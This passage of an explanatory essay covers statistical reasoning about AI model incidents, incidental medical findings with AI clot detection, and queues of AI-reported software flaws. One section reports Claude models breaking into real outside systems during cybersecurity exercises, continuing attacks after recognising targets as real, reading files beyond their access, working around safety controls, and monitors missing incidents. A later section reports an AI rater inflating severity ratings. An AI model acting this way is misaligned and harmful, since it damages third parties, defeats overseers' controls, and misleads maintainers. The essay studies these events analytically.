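The official reassurances also differ in how much they rule out. In their joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies denied an "immediate and widespread threat", which does not rule out an immediate threat to a few systems. Whitehouse denied any immediate threat. NIST (2026) published its own statement on 3 December, and Soghoian notes that the confidence NIST expressed seems to concern different research, which Anthropic had published that Monday.

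The published papers describe a theoretical attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new standards that governments want everyone to adopt. The attack would need a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. A supplier who mistook this attack for the secret discovery might postpone the move to the new standards, although the secret discovery is a reason to move sooner.

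Earlier in the year, Anthropic could reveal more. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named two algorithms, a signature scheme called HAWK and a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard one. No production system was affected, so naming them helped readers more than attackers. Attackers would learn where to look if Anthropic named algorithms that are in use.

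The silence caused harm. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves for its signatures, fell about 15% in a day, though there was no public evidence that anyone could use the findings to obtain a wallet's private keys. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat. The outpatient manager could not have found out whether her booking page was affected. She could still have asked the supplier which algorithms it used and when it would replace them, since the advice to move to the new standards is the same whichever algorithm is weak. According to Whitehouse, about 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, but a few very large services may carry most of that traffic, so the figure is little help in judging whether a small supplier has it.

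### One transcript and a tendency

The extent of a problem in an AI model's behaviour is how often the behaviour occurs and under what conditions. A transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did, can confirm that the model did something but not how often it does it, because the model may act differently the next time it faces the same situation.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four occurred in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

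In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from earlier points in the transcript, and in most of the new runs it continued the attack. They now think the model may have stopped by luck in the original run. Someone who read only that transcript might have concluded that the model stops when it identifies a target as real.

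Restarting a model this way also helps identify which conditions matter. When the researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorized, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when they made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The researchers also built a simulated exercise resembling the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The researchers designed the exercise around a known failure, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

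It is also hard to know what the 30% means for real systems. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so they might have held back on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had also repeatedly called its environment a simulation when it was real.

### The rule of three

Testers often look for a behaviour and never see it. Suppose they give a model 300 independent tasks and it misbehaves in none of them. If the true rate of misbehaviour is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate above 1% would have produced a clean result less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the rate.

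The same equation gives a general rule. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so if *n* independent trials produce no cases, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

Even after 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. If people give the model a million such tasks a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the testers need 30,000 trials without a failure.

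They also need the trials to be independent. If the 300 tasks are really ten scenarios that each ran thirty times, the testers have learned a lot about those ten but little about how many other scenarios would cause trouble. For that purpose *n* is closer to 10, and the bound is about 26%. (At such small numbers, the exact equation gives a lower figure than 3/*n*.)

Someone or something also has to notice each failure. If a monitor catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. When Anthropic tried out new monitors on its past incidents, one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worried the company most.

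The bound applies only to the mix of situations that the testers tried, so more trials of the same mix can't rule out problems in other situations. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. A million clean runs of its other exercises would have lowered the bound, 3/*n*, to three in a million without testing that situation.

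### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic also had to find out how many such incidents had already happened. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed that Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity exercise, and found three incidents. An AI agent had helped search for relevant transcripts and had missed a set. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic could not have found by reading the original 141,000 transcripts more carefully.

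The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

For estimating the rate of such behaviour, the number of runs in which a model had an attack to carry out and an open internet connection that it had been told did not exist would be a more informative denominator than all 481 million transcripts. The first scan set aside 98% of the transcripts because it found no sign of internet access, and a model that can't reach the internet can't break into anyone's systems through it. The wider search is better evidence on whether Anthropic had overlooked another serious incident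 in its records, though it depends on the first scan recognising signs of access and on Claude correctly judging the behaviour of other Claude models. A milder incident would not appear in the result, because the company reported only cases at least as severe as the four.

### Who assigned the labels

Anthropic itself judges the four incidents to be serious and more severe than anything in its earlier reports on its models, but not a new kind of misalignment, since each model was pursuing the task it had been given. Its view has changed since July, when it described the first three as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

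Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that monitoring during internal use caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response, and a long task may need hundreds. If a task took 200 completions and each had a 0.01% chance of such behaviour, about 2% of tasks would contain at least one case. Anthropic's internal work may also differ from what customers do.

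In a separate incident, an outside testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic labeled the incident "low severity". Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain.

Anthropic reports that METR's tests of the model were consistent with its rating of low risk from automated AI research, which is a separate risk from misalignment.

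### What a non-expert can ask for

Suppose the supplier writes to the outpatient manager that it has checked its other customers and found no sign of misuse. She can ask how many hospitals it checked and how many use the system. She can ask what it did at each one, because running the test is different from sending an email and counting the replies. And she can ask what it left out. A useful answer might read:

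> We ran the test at 52 of our 60 hospitals, and the page leaked at 29. We searched the last 90 days of logs at those 29 for any account that opened more than 20 bookings in an hour. We have not tested the other eight hospitals, which run the software on their own servers, or searched any earlier logs.

So 29 is a minimum, and the eight unchecked hospitals could raise it to 37. She should not assume that they resemble the other 52, because the supplier didn't leave them out at random. (The unreviewed candidates on Anthropic's dashboard raise the same difficulty.) The search would also miss someone who opened 15 bookings an hour, or a violent husband who looked up a single appointment. She may need a specialist to say whether a better search is possible, but she can tell without one that "no sign of misuse" means no sign of one kind of misuse, at 29 hospitals, since September.

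## Deciding whether to act on a true medical finding

Once the supplier knows which hospitals have the faulty booking page, it will probably repair the page at all of them. The work takes two days, and the supplier can restore the old version if the repair goes wrong. A surgeon can't restore a kidney after removing it, so doctors have more reason than software developers to ask whether a real problem is better left alone. They also have decades of evidence, because many countries record how many people are diagnosed with a disease and how many die of it. If diagnoses triple over thirty years while deaths stay level, the extra diagnoses have probably not saved many lives.

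### Why finding more disease may not help

Much of this evidence concerns incidental findings, such as a lump on a kidney that shows up on a scan for stomach pain. Davenport, a radiologist, estimates that 20–40% of CT scans contain at least one. He accepts that some of these findings save lives, but argues that most do not improve the patient's health and that pursuing them often does harm. His article is an opinion piece with no new data, but much of the argument is simple arithmetic.

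Length bias means that scans detect slow-growing diseases more often than fast-growing ones. Suppose 100 people have a slow-growing tumour that a scan could detect at any time between the ages of 50 and 70. Another 100 develop a fast-growing tumour that is detectable for only one of those twenty years before it causes symptoms. If everyone has one scan at a random time in those twenty years, the scans will detect all 100 slow tumours but only about five of the fast ones, so about 95% of the detected tumours will be slow even though half the patients develop a fast one.

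Lead-time bias makes early detection look as if it prolongs life. In an example from Davenport, a cancer becomes visible on a scan two years after it starts, causes symptoms after three years and kills after five. A patient diagnosed when symptoms appear lives for two more years. If a scan happens to reveal the cancer a year earlier and treatment makes no difference, the patient still dies on the same day, but survival seems 50% longer because it is counted as three years from diagnosis instead of two.

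Overdiagnosis of harmless cancers distorts the statistics further. If 100 people have a dangerous cancer and 50 of them are alive five years later, the survival rate is 50%. If scans then find 100 more people with harmless cancers, 150 out of 200 survive and the rate rises to 75%. The same 50 people still die, and another 100 may have had an operation they didn't need.

Doctors can rarely identify an overdiagnosed patient, because someone who has lost a harmless tumour looks just like someone whose life the surgeon saved. The evidence has to come from whole populations. Davenport gives these figures for the United States:

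| Cancer | Period | Diagnoses per 100,000 people | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 1975 to 2009 | 4.9, rising to 14.3 | 0.5 throughout |
| Kidney | 1975 to 2019 (deaths to 2020) | 6.82, rising to 15.85 | 3.61, falling to 3.44 |

Level death rates do not prove overdiagnosis on their own. Kidney cancer may have become more common while better treatment kept deaths level. This explanation works less well for thyroid cancer in South Korea, where a government-sponsored screening programme led to a fifteenfold increase in diagnoses with no change in deaths. In 2014 a public campaign discouraged screening, and diagnoses then fell by about 30% and thyroid operations by about 35%. Less screening doesn't make a disease rarer, so much of the earlier increase in diagnoses must have come from screening.

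The harm can be serious. Davenport cites a study of 15 million older Americans in which every 1,000 additional people scanned was associated with about four additional kidney removals. Of the patients who lost a kidney, 4.3% died within 90 days. That is roughly one death for every 5,800 additional people scanned, though some of those patients might have died of their cancer without the operation.

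Doctors still shouldn't ignore incidental findings in general. A small lung nodule in a heavy smoker is more worrying than the same nodule in a young person who has never smoked. Davenport also thinks early detection works best for cancers that grow at an intermediate speed, according to the Radiological Society of North America's article *Knowing When to Respond to Incidental Findings*. Very slow cancers may never matter, and very fast ones usually cause symptoms before anyone finds them by chance.

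### More lung clots in Dublin

AI systems can increase the number of incidental findings without anyone ordering another scan. One of the best-documented examples is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. A large clot can kill, and the usual treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents new clots but makes bleeding more likely. The lung's main arteries branch into lobar, then segmental, then small subsegmental arteries, and clots in the smaller branches are easier to miss.

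In February 2023 a large Dublin hospital introduced software from the company Aidoc that searches CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. When it flags a scan, a trainee radiologist sees an alert with the suspicious area highlighted and decides whether the clot is real. If the radiologist can't tell, the patient has a second scan designed to show the lung arteries. If the clot is real, a doctor sees the patient the same day.

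O’Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, compared the last four months of 2022 with the same months of 2023. They included 10,411 scans that doctors had ordered for reasons other than a suspected lung clot, and counted the clots that radiologists had reported:

| Largest artery containing the clot | 2022, before the AI tool | 2023, with the AI tool |
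|---|---|---|
| Main | 7 | 3 |
| Lobar | 4 | 6 |
| Segmental | 4 | 23 |
| Subsegmental | 2 | 3 |
| All clots | 17 of 4,888 scans (0.35%) | 35 of 5,523 scans (0.63%) |

The detection rate nearly doubled, and segmental clots account for the whole increase. In the main and lobar arteries, where a clot is most dangerous, radiologists reported 11 clots before the tool was introduced and 9 afterwards.

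The tool raised 27 alerts, of which 21 (77.8%) were real. It missed another 11 clots that radiologists reported, and three more were on scans it never analysed. O'Herlihy and colleagues can't say how much of the increase came from the alerts and how much from radiologists looking at the lung arteries more carefully because they knew about the tool. The mix of scans also changed, with more than three times as many scans of the heart's arteries in 2023.

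The 77.8% may be slightly too high. O'Herlihy and colleagues took the original radiology report as the truth and did not have anyone search all the images again. If a radiologist mistook a shadow for a clot because of an alert, the study would count it as a real clot. Radiologists may have become more cautious in one respect, since they recommended a second, dedicated scan for 57% of the incidental clots in 2023, compared with 29% in 2022, but the group was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

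Doctors immediately changed the treatment of 40 of the 52 patients with a clot (77%), usually by starting an anticoagulant or increasing the dose. This figure covers both periods, so it doesn't show how doctors treated the additional clots. In *Correlating Patient Symptoms and CT Morphology in AI-Detected Incidental Pulmonary Embolisms*, Abed, Brandstetter and Hergan (2025) examined 41 clots that Aidoc's software had found in Salzburg. Only four of the patients had symptoms, and none had signs of strain on the heart. The Salzburg doctors were more hesitant, and gave anticoagulants to between half and three fifths of the patients, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. One untreated patient had another lung clot within six months.

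The Dublin radiologists could usually tell from the scan whether an alert was real. O'Herlihy and colleagues leave open whether the additional clots need treatment. Several guidelines recommend treating incidental clots like clots that cause symptoms, but this advice is based mostly on expert opinion. The guidelines were also written for clots that radiologists had noticed without AI. Most of the clots in Dublin in 2022 were in the main or lobar arteries, while most of those in 2023 were further out, so advice that suited the 2022 clots may not suit the 2023 ones.

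### Clots that nobody treated

The obvious experiment would be to leave some of these clots alone and see what happens. Wiklund, Medson and Elf (2023), in *Unreported incidental pulmonary embolism in patients with cancer*, found patients whose clots had been left alone by accident. They searched cancer patients' chest scans from 2014 to mid-2019 for clots that the original radiologists had not reported. According to *When the Unexpected Is Prevalent*, a summary by Aidoc, whose software helped with the search, 252 of the 350 incidental clots (72%) had gone unreported.

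The researchers left out patients who were taking anticoagulants for other reasons, because those patients could not show what happens without treatment. This left 171 patients with an untreated clot, whom the researchers matched with 323 similar cancer patients without one. They followed both groups for a year through their medical records. Among the 121 patients with an untreated clot who had another scan, the clot had completely gone in 86 (71%) by the first follow-up scan.

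But many patients had further trouble. O’Herlihy and colleagues, summarising the study, write that almost a quarter had a growing or new lung clot. Aidoc gives a higher figure of 51 out of 171 (30%), probably because it includes clots in the legs. The risk depended on where the original clot was:

| Original clot | Patients | Growing or new clot within a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 323 | 21 (6.5%) |
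| One subsegmental artery | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Several subsegmental arteries | 39 | 12 (31%) |
| Segmental artery | 89 | 29 (33%) |
| Lobar or main artery | 14 | 6 (43%) |

(Aidoc's summary prints "4/39" beside 30.8% for the patients with several subsegmental clots. Only 12 out of 39 gives that percentage, and only 12 fits the total of 51, which leaves four for the patients with a single one.)

The 30% figure does not justify treating every clot, nor does the disappearance of 71% justify ignoring them all. Patients with larger or multiple clots were about five times as likely as the comparison group to have another, which is a strong reason not to ignore those clots. Even when the original clot had disappeared, 16 of the 86 patients later had a new one, so a clear follow-up scan did not rule out another clot.

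On the other hand, Wiklund and colleagues identified 47 low-risk patients. Their cancer had not spread and was not a type especially likely to cause clots, and their clots involved no more than three vessels. Only two had another clot, so treating the whole group would have exposed 45 people to a risk of bleeding for no benefit. The study found no statistically significant increase in risk for patients with one subsegmental clot, but that doesn't show these clots are harmless, because with four cases among 29 patients, the true risk could be anywhere from about 4% to 32%.

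The study also had no treated group, so it can't show how many of the new clots anticoagulants would have prevented or how many patients would have bled. The ASCO Post describes a separate study of 695 cancer patients with incidental lung clots, 97% of whom received anticoagulants. Within a year, 6.0% had another clot and 5.7% had a major bleed. The difference between this 6% and the 30% in the Dublin study would be a large benefit, but it may not be due to treatment, because the patients and hospitals were different and radiologists had not missed the clots in the treated patients. The comparison suggests that treatment is worthwhile for cancer patients with larger clots. It is weaker evidence about the Dublin patients, only 37% of whom were known to have cancer.

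### The treatment threshold

A doctor who has to choose before better evidence arrives can use a rule that the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published in 1975. They considered a patient who may or may not have a disease. Let *p* be the probability of disease, *B* the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. On average, treatment does more good than harm if

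*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

which can be rearranged as

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The doctor should treat a patient with a 15% chance of having the disease but not one with a 5% chance. The threshold is higher for treatments that are more dangerous or less effective.

In the Dublin cases the radiologist has already confirmed the clot, but the chance that it will lead to harm if untreated is still uncertain. The same formula applies if *p* is that chance, *B* is the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise have another clot, and *H* is the harm of treating one who would not.

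We can estimate the harm from *RIETE*, an international registry of patients with clots. It includes 2,135 people with subsegmental lung clots, nearly all of whom took anticoagulants. *Clinical Significance and Outcome in Patients with Asymptomatic Versus Symptomatic Subsegmental Pulmonary Embolism* reports that 54 of them (2.5%) had a major bleed during treatment. Suppose that the drugs caused all of these bleeds, that they prevent 80% of further clots, and that a major bleed and another clot each count as one unit of harm. Then *H* is 0.025, and *B* is 0.8 − 0.025, or 0.775, because patients who benefit can bleed too. The threshold is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.775), or 3.1%.

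The actual risk happens to be almost the same. *Integrated management of acute pulmonary embolism and the post-pulmonary embolism syndrome*, a review from October 2026, describes a study of 266 patients who had subsegmental clots, no clot in the large veins of the legs and no anticoagulants. Within 90 days, 3.1% had another clot. The match is a coincidence, since the 80% is an assumption and the registry's patients may have taken the drugs for longer than 90 days. But it shows why specialists disagree about these clots. The average patient is close to the threshold, and a small change in either the risk of bleeding or the patient's priorities can reverse the decision:

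| Patient | Chance that the drugs cause a major bleed | A bleed compared with another clot | Threshold for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average patient in the registry | 2.5% | Equally bad | 3.1% |
| Same patient, but more afraid of bleeding | 2.5% | Twice as bad | 6.3% |
| Patient with a recent stomach ulcer | 8% (invented) | Equally bad | 10% |

The risk of another clot also varies. In the same study of untreated patients, the rate was 1.8% in those aged 65 or younger and 5.5% in older patients, according to Physician's Weekly, although the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. If these rates are right, older patients are above the average threshold of 3.1% and younger ones are below it. But older people also tend to bleed more easily, which raises their threshold. The researchers concluded that their results supported anticoagulants.

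The choice is easier for the cancer patients with segmental clots. If we take the 5.7% rate of major bleeding in the treated cancer patients as the harm and keep the other assumptions, the one-year threshold is 7.1%. About 33% of the untreated patients with segmental clots had another clot, which is far above the threshold. The rate among the 47 low-risk patients was 4%, which is below it.

The registry can't show whether treatment did more harm than good, because nearly all its patients were treated and we don't know how many further clots they would have had without treatment. They had 54 major bleeds but only 14 further lung clots with symptoms, and 12 died of bleeding compared with six who died of another lung clot. However, they had few further clots partly because they were taking drugs that prevent them.

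Randomised trials can test whether treating a finding helps patients. Veeva's *Stopping anticoagulation for isolated or incidental subsegmental pulmonary embolism* describes a plan for a British trial to assign 1,466 patients to either standard anticoagulants or none. The trial covers only subsegmental clots, whereas the increase in Dublin was in segmental ones, so even a clear result will not settle the question that O'Herlihy and colleagues raised.

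### Rules for doctors who are not specialists

A family doctor can't work out a threshold for every unexpected shadow on a scan, and often can't interpret the scan either. Guidelines help by doing the calculation in advance. The best-known example comes from the Fleischner Society, a group of specialists in chest imaging, whose 2017 rules cover nodules (small round spots) in the lung. For a single solid nodule, the rules are roughly as follows:

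| Size of nodule | Patient at low risk of lung cancer | Patient at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 mm | No routine follow-up | Scan after 12 months is optional |
| 6–8 mm | Scan after 6–12 months, then consider another at 18–24 months | Scan after 6–12 months and again at 18–24 months |
| Over 8 mm | Consider a scan after 3 months, a PET/CT scan or a biopsy | Same |

The radiologist reports the nodule's size, and the doctor knows whether the patient smokes. Those two facts let a doctor who couldn't find the nodule on the scan choose a reasonable next step. The rules also include a threshold of the kind Pauker and Kassirer described. The society set the limit at 6 mm so that routine follow-up begins where the risk of cancer reaches roughly 1%.

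The doctor still has to know when the rules do not apply. The rules exclude patients under 35, patients with a weakened immune system and patients who already have cancer, in whom a tiny nodule may mean the cancer has spread. Someone who looked only at a nodule's size could wrongly reassure the patients who need a specialist.

Researchers have followed many people with lung nodules, so they know fairly well how the risk of cancer rises with nodule size. They know much less about whether following such rules helps patients live longer. Davenport writes that most of the American College of Radiology's recommended procedures for incidental findings lack evidence on patients' outcomes or on cost-effectiveness. Scott, Slavotinek and Glasziou (2024), in *First do no harm in responding to incidental imaging findings*, add that many organs have no guidelines at all, and that few controlled trials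 have tested what to do about a finding. An overseer who follows a guideline is relying on specialists' consensus, which is usually better than guessing but may change when someone runs the trial.

For subsegmental lung clots, the October 2026 review considers watching without anticoagulants defensible only if the patient has a single clot that an expert has confirmed, no clot in the large leg veins, enough heart and lung reserve, no active cancer or other lasting risk factor, and reliable follow-up. A non-specialist can check most of these in the patient's notes but needs a radiologist to confirm the single clot. She could also misread the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), which states that patients whose lung clots cause no symptoms can safely go home from the emergency room. That advice is about hospital admission, and these patients may still need anticoagulants.

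Doctors often do not pursue the follow-up recommended for an incidental finding. In *Clinical Relevance and Follow-Up of Incidental CT Imaging Findings for COVID-19 Diagnosis*, Marty, Kerber and colleagues (2025) looked at 683 pandemic-era chest scans in Zurich and found 94 with an incidental finding. They judged that 63 of the findings (67%) would not impair the patient at all and that five could cause severe permanent harm. Doctors did not pursue the recommended follow-up in 45 cases (48%).

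The 48% figure probably makes the doctors look worse than they were. The radiologists had recommended no further evaluation for 25 of the 94 findings, and 45 findings led to a scan, a biopsy or some other outcome. Unless doctors investigated many findings against the radiologists' advice, the 45 findings counted as "ignored" must include some that needed no action. Marty and colleagues also relied on medical records, which could have left out conversations in which a doctor and a patient decided to leave a finding alone.

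Doctors can also order too much follow-up. Scott and colleagues describe a hospital project on ovarian cysts in which radiologists and other specialists agreed on common recommendations. Doctors went from following the guideline in 50% of cases to 80%, and unnecessary or too frequent follow-up fell from 34% of cases to 10%. This suggests that much of the excess came from unclear or conflicting advice, which a hospital can correct without training every doctor to read scans.

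### What the patient can decide

The patient usually knows less about the scan than anyone else involved. She can't tell a segmental artery from a subsegmental one, and her courage or worry won't change the chance that her clot leads to another. She therefore can't help estimate *p* in the threshold.

A patient's own priorities matter a great deal to *H* and *B*. A roofer who could fall at work may fear bleeding more than another clot, while a woman whose sister died of a lung clot may accept a considerable risk of bleeding to feel protected. The average patient in the registry should have treatment if the risk of another clot is above 3.1%, but for someone who considers a bleed twice as bad, the threshold is 6.3%. If the risk is 5%, two patients with identical scans can rightly make opposite choices.

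To apply her preferences, the patient needs numbers she can compare. *Unsuspected Pulmonary Embolism in Cancer Patients*, from the NHS in England, says that small clots can grow and cause symptoms if left untreated. This is true, but "can" could mean a risk of 2% or 40%. She could ask her doctor how many out of 100 people like her would have another clot with and without treatment, and how many would have a serious bleed. The doctor may well not know this for a small clot that only an AI tool noticed, but learning that is useful too. She might then choose to wait and have another scan, if waiting is safe.

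Other preferences concern the uncertainty itself. Davenport writes in the RSNA article that some patients want a biopsy to be certain, while others prefer reassurance and no further tests. Anxiety is a real harm of waiting, and a doctor who counts only clots and bleeds will leave it out. But a patient needs to know the risks before she can fairly weigh her anxiety. If she asks for surgery because she believes every cancer kills, she is mistaken about *p*, and her doctor should correct the mistake before treating the request as a preference.

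### Whether to report everything

One response is that radiologists should report every abnormality and let patients and their doctors decide. Davenport, though he criticizes incidental findings, thinks a radiologist who decides alone not to tell a patient about a finding takes away her right to decide for herself. Radiologists are also poorly placed to judge what matters, because they often have only a short note about why the doctor ordered the scan. A patient scanned for stomach pain may have smoked for forty years without the radiologist being told.

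There is some evidence that reporting leads to discoveries. The RSNA article describes a programme at Duke University in which trained staff made sure patients and doctors heard about unexpected, non-emergency findings. It handled 3,542 examinations in a year, and 11% of the findings led to a cancer diagnosis. It also led to more than 2,000 follow-up scans and over 100 procedures. But the South Korean campaign shows why more diagnoses do not necessarily mean better health. Finding out how many patients the Duke programme helped would require comparing its patients with similar ones who never heard about their findings.

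Critics of reporting everything reply that a report can lead to more testing. Scott and colleagues note that radiologists frequently recommend more imaging even when they describe a pancreatic cyst as "likely benign". The next scan may show something else, and a doctor who fears a lawsuit will find it hard to stop testing. Some radiologists have therefore asked whether they should leave certain harmless findings out of their reports.

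Much of this harm comes from what radiologists recommend and how they word it, and they can change both without hiding anything. Scott and colleagues want reports to say plainly when a finding is likely benign, without hinting at cancer, and to cite the relevant guideline for any further scan they recommend. By writing "most people with a cyst like this never have a problem, and it needs no follow-up", for example, a radiologist can respect the patient's right to know without pushing her towards more tests.

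AI tools make this harder because hospitals can easily run them on scans that nobody would otherwise look at again. Specialists at Emory University discussed the problem in the ACR Bulletin (2023). Most agreed that if an AI tool flags something during a patient's care, a doctor should review it and tell the patient if necessary, as if a radiologist had spotted it. They took a different view of research or quality checks on thousands of old scans, where reviewing every alert and contacting every patient may be impractical. They disagreed about whether patients should see alerts that a radiologist has dismissed.

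Showing patients the dismissed alerts would probably do more harm than good. In Dublin the AI tool raised six false alerts, one of which marked enlarged lymph nodes as a clot. A patient who read "AI: possible clot" next to "radiologist: no clot" could not tell which was right. She might ask for another scan, with more radiation and another chance of an incidental finding. If the radiologist had been unsure, she would have good reason to see the alert, but then the report should mention the doubt anyway.

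Withholding a confirmed finding is also different from deciding not to search for it. The South Korean campaign advised healthy people against having the test, but did not ask doctors to conceal cancers. A hospital can make a similar choice when it decides which AI tools to run, on which patients, and how sensitive to make them. If nobody knows whether treating small clots helps, the hospital could search only in patients whose care would change with the result, or run the tool as part of a trial. Davenport wants trials in which one group of patients has no follow-up.

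The patient can take part in that choice only if someone asks her before the scan, when she can still decide calmly whether she would want to know about a small abnormality that doctors might not be able to interpret. Once the radiologist has seen a spot on her kidney, asking whether she wants to hear about it tells her that something was found. Scott and colleagues report that doctors rarely warn patients that a scan may reveal something unrelated to their symptoms.

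## Ordering fixes when confirmed findings exceed the people to handle them

A software maintainer may receive 45 reports in one email and have to choose which to handle first. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 (71%), and Anthropic knew of fixes for 629 (12%).

### Why repairs lag behind reports

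The gap was similar in May, when maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws reported to them (14%). Anthropic gave three reasons at the time. Many reports were recent, and maintainers usually have 90 days before the finder publishes the details. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and although Anthropic has Claude search for these repairs, it probably misses some. Finally, many maintainers had more work than they could do, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

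The 90-day window may explain less of the gap in November, because it had already ended for any report sent before early August. The headline figures don't separate old reports from new ones, so we can't tell from them how much less. Anthropic wrote in May that a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to repair on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already repaired, which would leave out the slowest ones.

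Flaws also wait to be reported to maintainers. In May, Anthropic had another 827 confirmed high or critical flaws that it had not yet reported. There is a further delay after maintainers fix a flaw, because the fix protects nobody until people install it.

Maintainers can also stop accepting reports. Posts published alongside *Scrutinize our assessments* say that curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. Customers with paid support contracts still got help, so curl prioritized security work that month by who was paying.

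The security firm Trail of Bits publishes a similar, undated dashboard of the bugs it has reported:

| | Anthropic | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 680 | 70 |
| Findings reported | 5,087 | 2,036 |
| Repaired | 629 (12%) | 466 (23%) |

Trail of Bits lists another 213 findings with fixes awaiting the maintainers' approval, and 1,357 as "reported + confirmed". The three numbers add up to 2,036, so the 1,357 are apparently only the findings that have not reached the repair stage, not all the confirmed ones.

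Trail of Bits's higher repair rate may be due to the fixes it supplies. Nearly every issue on its public list links to a proposed code change. But it works with far fewer projects than Anthropic, and it counts a repair once maintainers accept the change, whereas Anthropic waits until they release it. Supplied fixes can also leave maintainers with work. Stenberg writes that some of the changes suggested by Anthropic's OSS Scanner were almost exactly right, but that more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the repair.

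### A queue of 100 real findings

Suppose the supplier of the hospital's booking system has 100 confirmed findings, 20 of them severe, and its developers can repair 20 before the next release. If the severity ratings are accurate and the developers follow them, they repair all 20 severe flaws. If they choose at random, they repair four of the severe flaws on average.

Now suppose an AI system rates the findings and labels 80 of them "high", including all 20 severe ones. The developers can't tell the 80 apart, so they take 20 of them in whatever order they arrived. On average a quarter of those are severe. In general, if the rater labels *n* findings high and includes every severe one, the developers repair an average of 20 × 20/*n* severe flaws:

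| How the developers choose | Findings labelled high | Severe flaws repaired | Severe flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate ratings | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Mildly inflated ratings | 30 | 13 | 7 |
| Heavily inflated ratings | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Random order | None | 4 | 16 |

The mild case is close to what Anthropic's reviewers found in May, when they downgraded 31% of Claude's real high and critical findings. The heavy case is worse than any measured for Claude. But inflated severity ratings also do more harm when severe flaws are common. In Garrity's comparison, Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. At those rates, developers with time for 20 repairs would fix about 11 severe flaws if they followed Claude's label and about 10 if they chose at random.

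Every finding here is real and every repair removes a flaw, so a manager who looks only at the number of repairs and the share of findings that were real will see a perfect record even though 15 severe flaws remain.

Inflation does this damage by giving findings of different severity the same label. If a rater added one point to every score, the order would stay the same and the developers would repair the same 20 flaws, as long as no scores hit the top of the scale.

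The developers can recover much of the loss by rating the findings again. Suppose the team has 160 hours, a repair takes eight hours, and a new rating takes one. They re-rate the 80 "high" findings one at a time and repair only the severe ones. On average, one in four is severe, so each severe repair takes 12 hours including the ratings, and the team can repair about 13 severe findings instead of five. Under these assumptions, re-rating is worthwhile as long as it takes less than six hours per finding. The real gain would be smaller because the second rater also makes mistakes.

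### The SSVC decision tree

Even an accurate severity rating leaves out much of what an organisation needs to know, such as whether anyone is attacking the flaw. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) combines several such facts into a recommended action instead of a score. It was developed by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws. SSVC has separate decision trees for different roles. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* describes the one for organisations that run software and must decide how soon to install a fix.

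The first question is about exploitation. The answer is "active" if there is credible public evidence that attackers are using the flaw, "public PoC" (proof of concept) if a working attack is public or the method is well known, and "none" otherwise. For a published flaw, anyone can look this up in the supplier's notice or the US National Vulnerability Database. The answer can change quickly, so the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2022), which has its own version of the tree, advises recording the date beside it.

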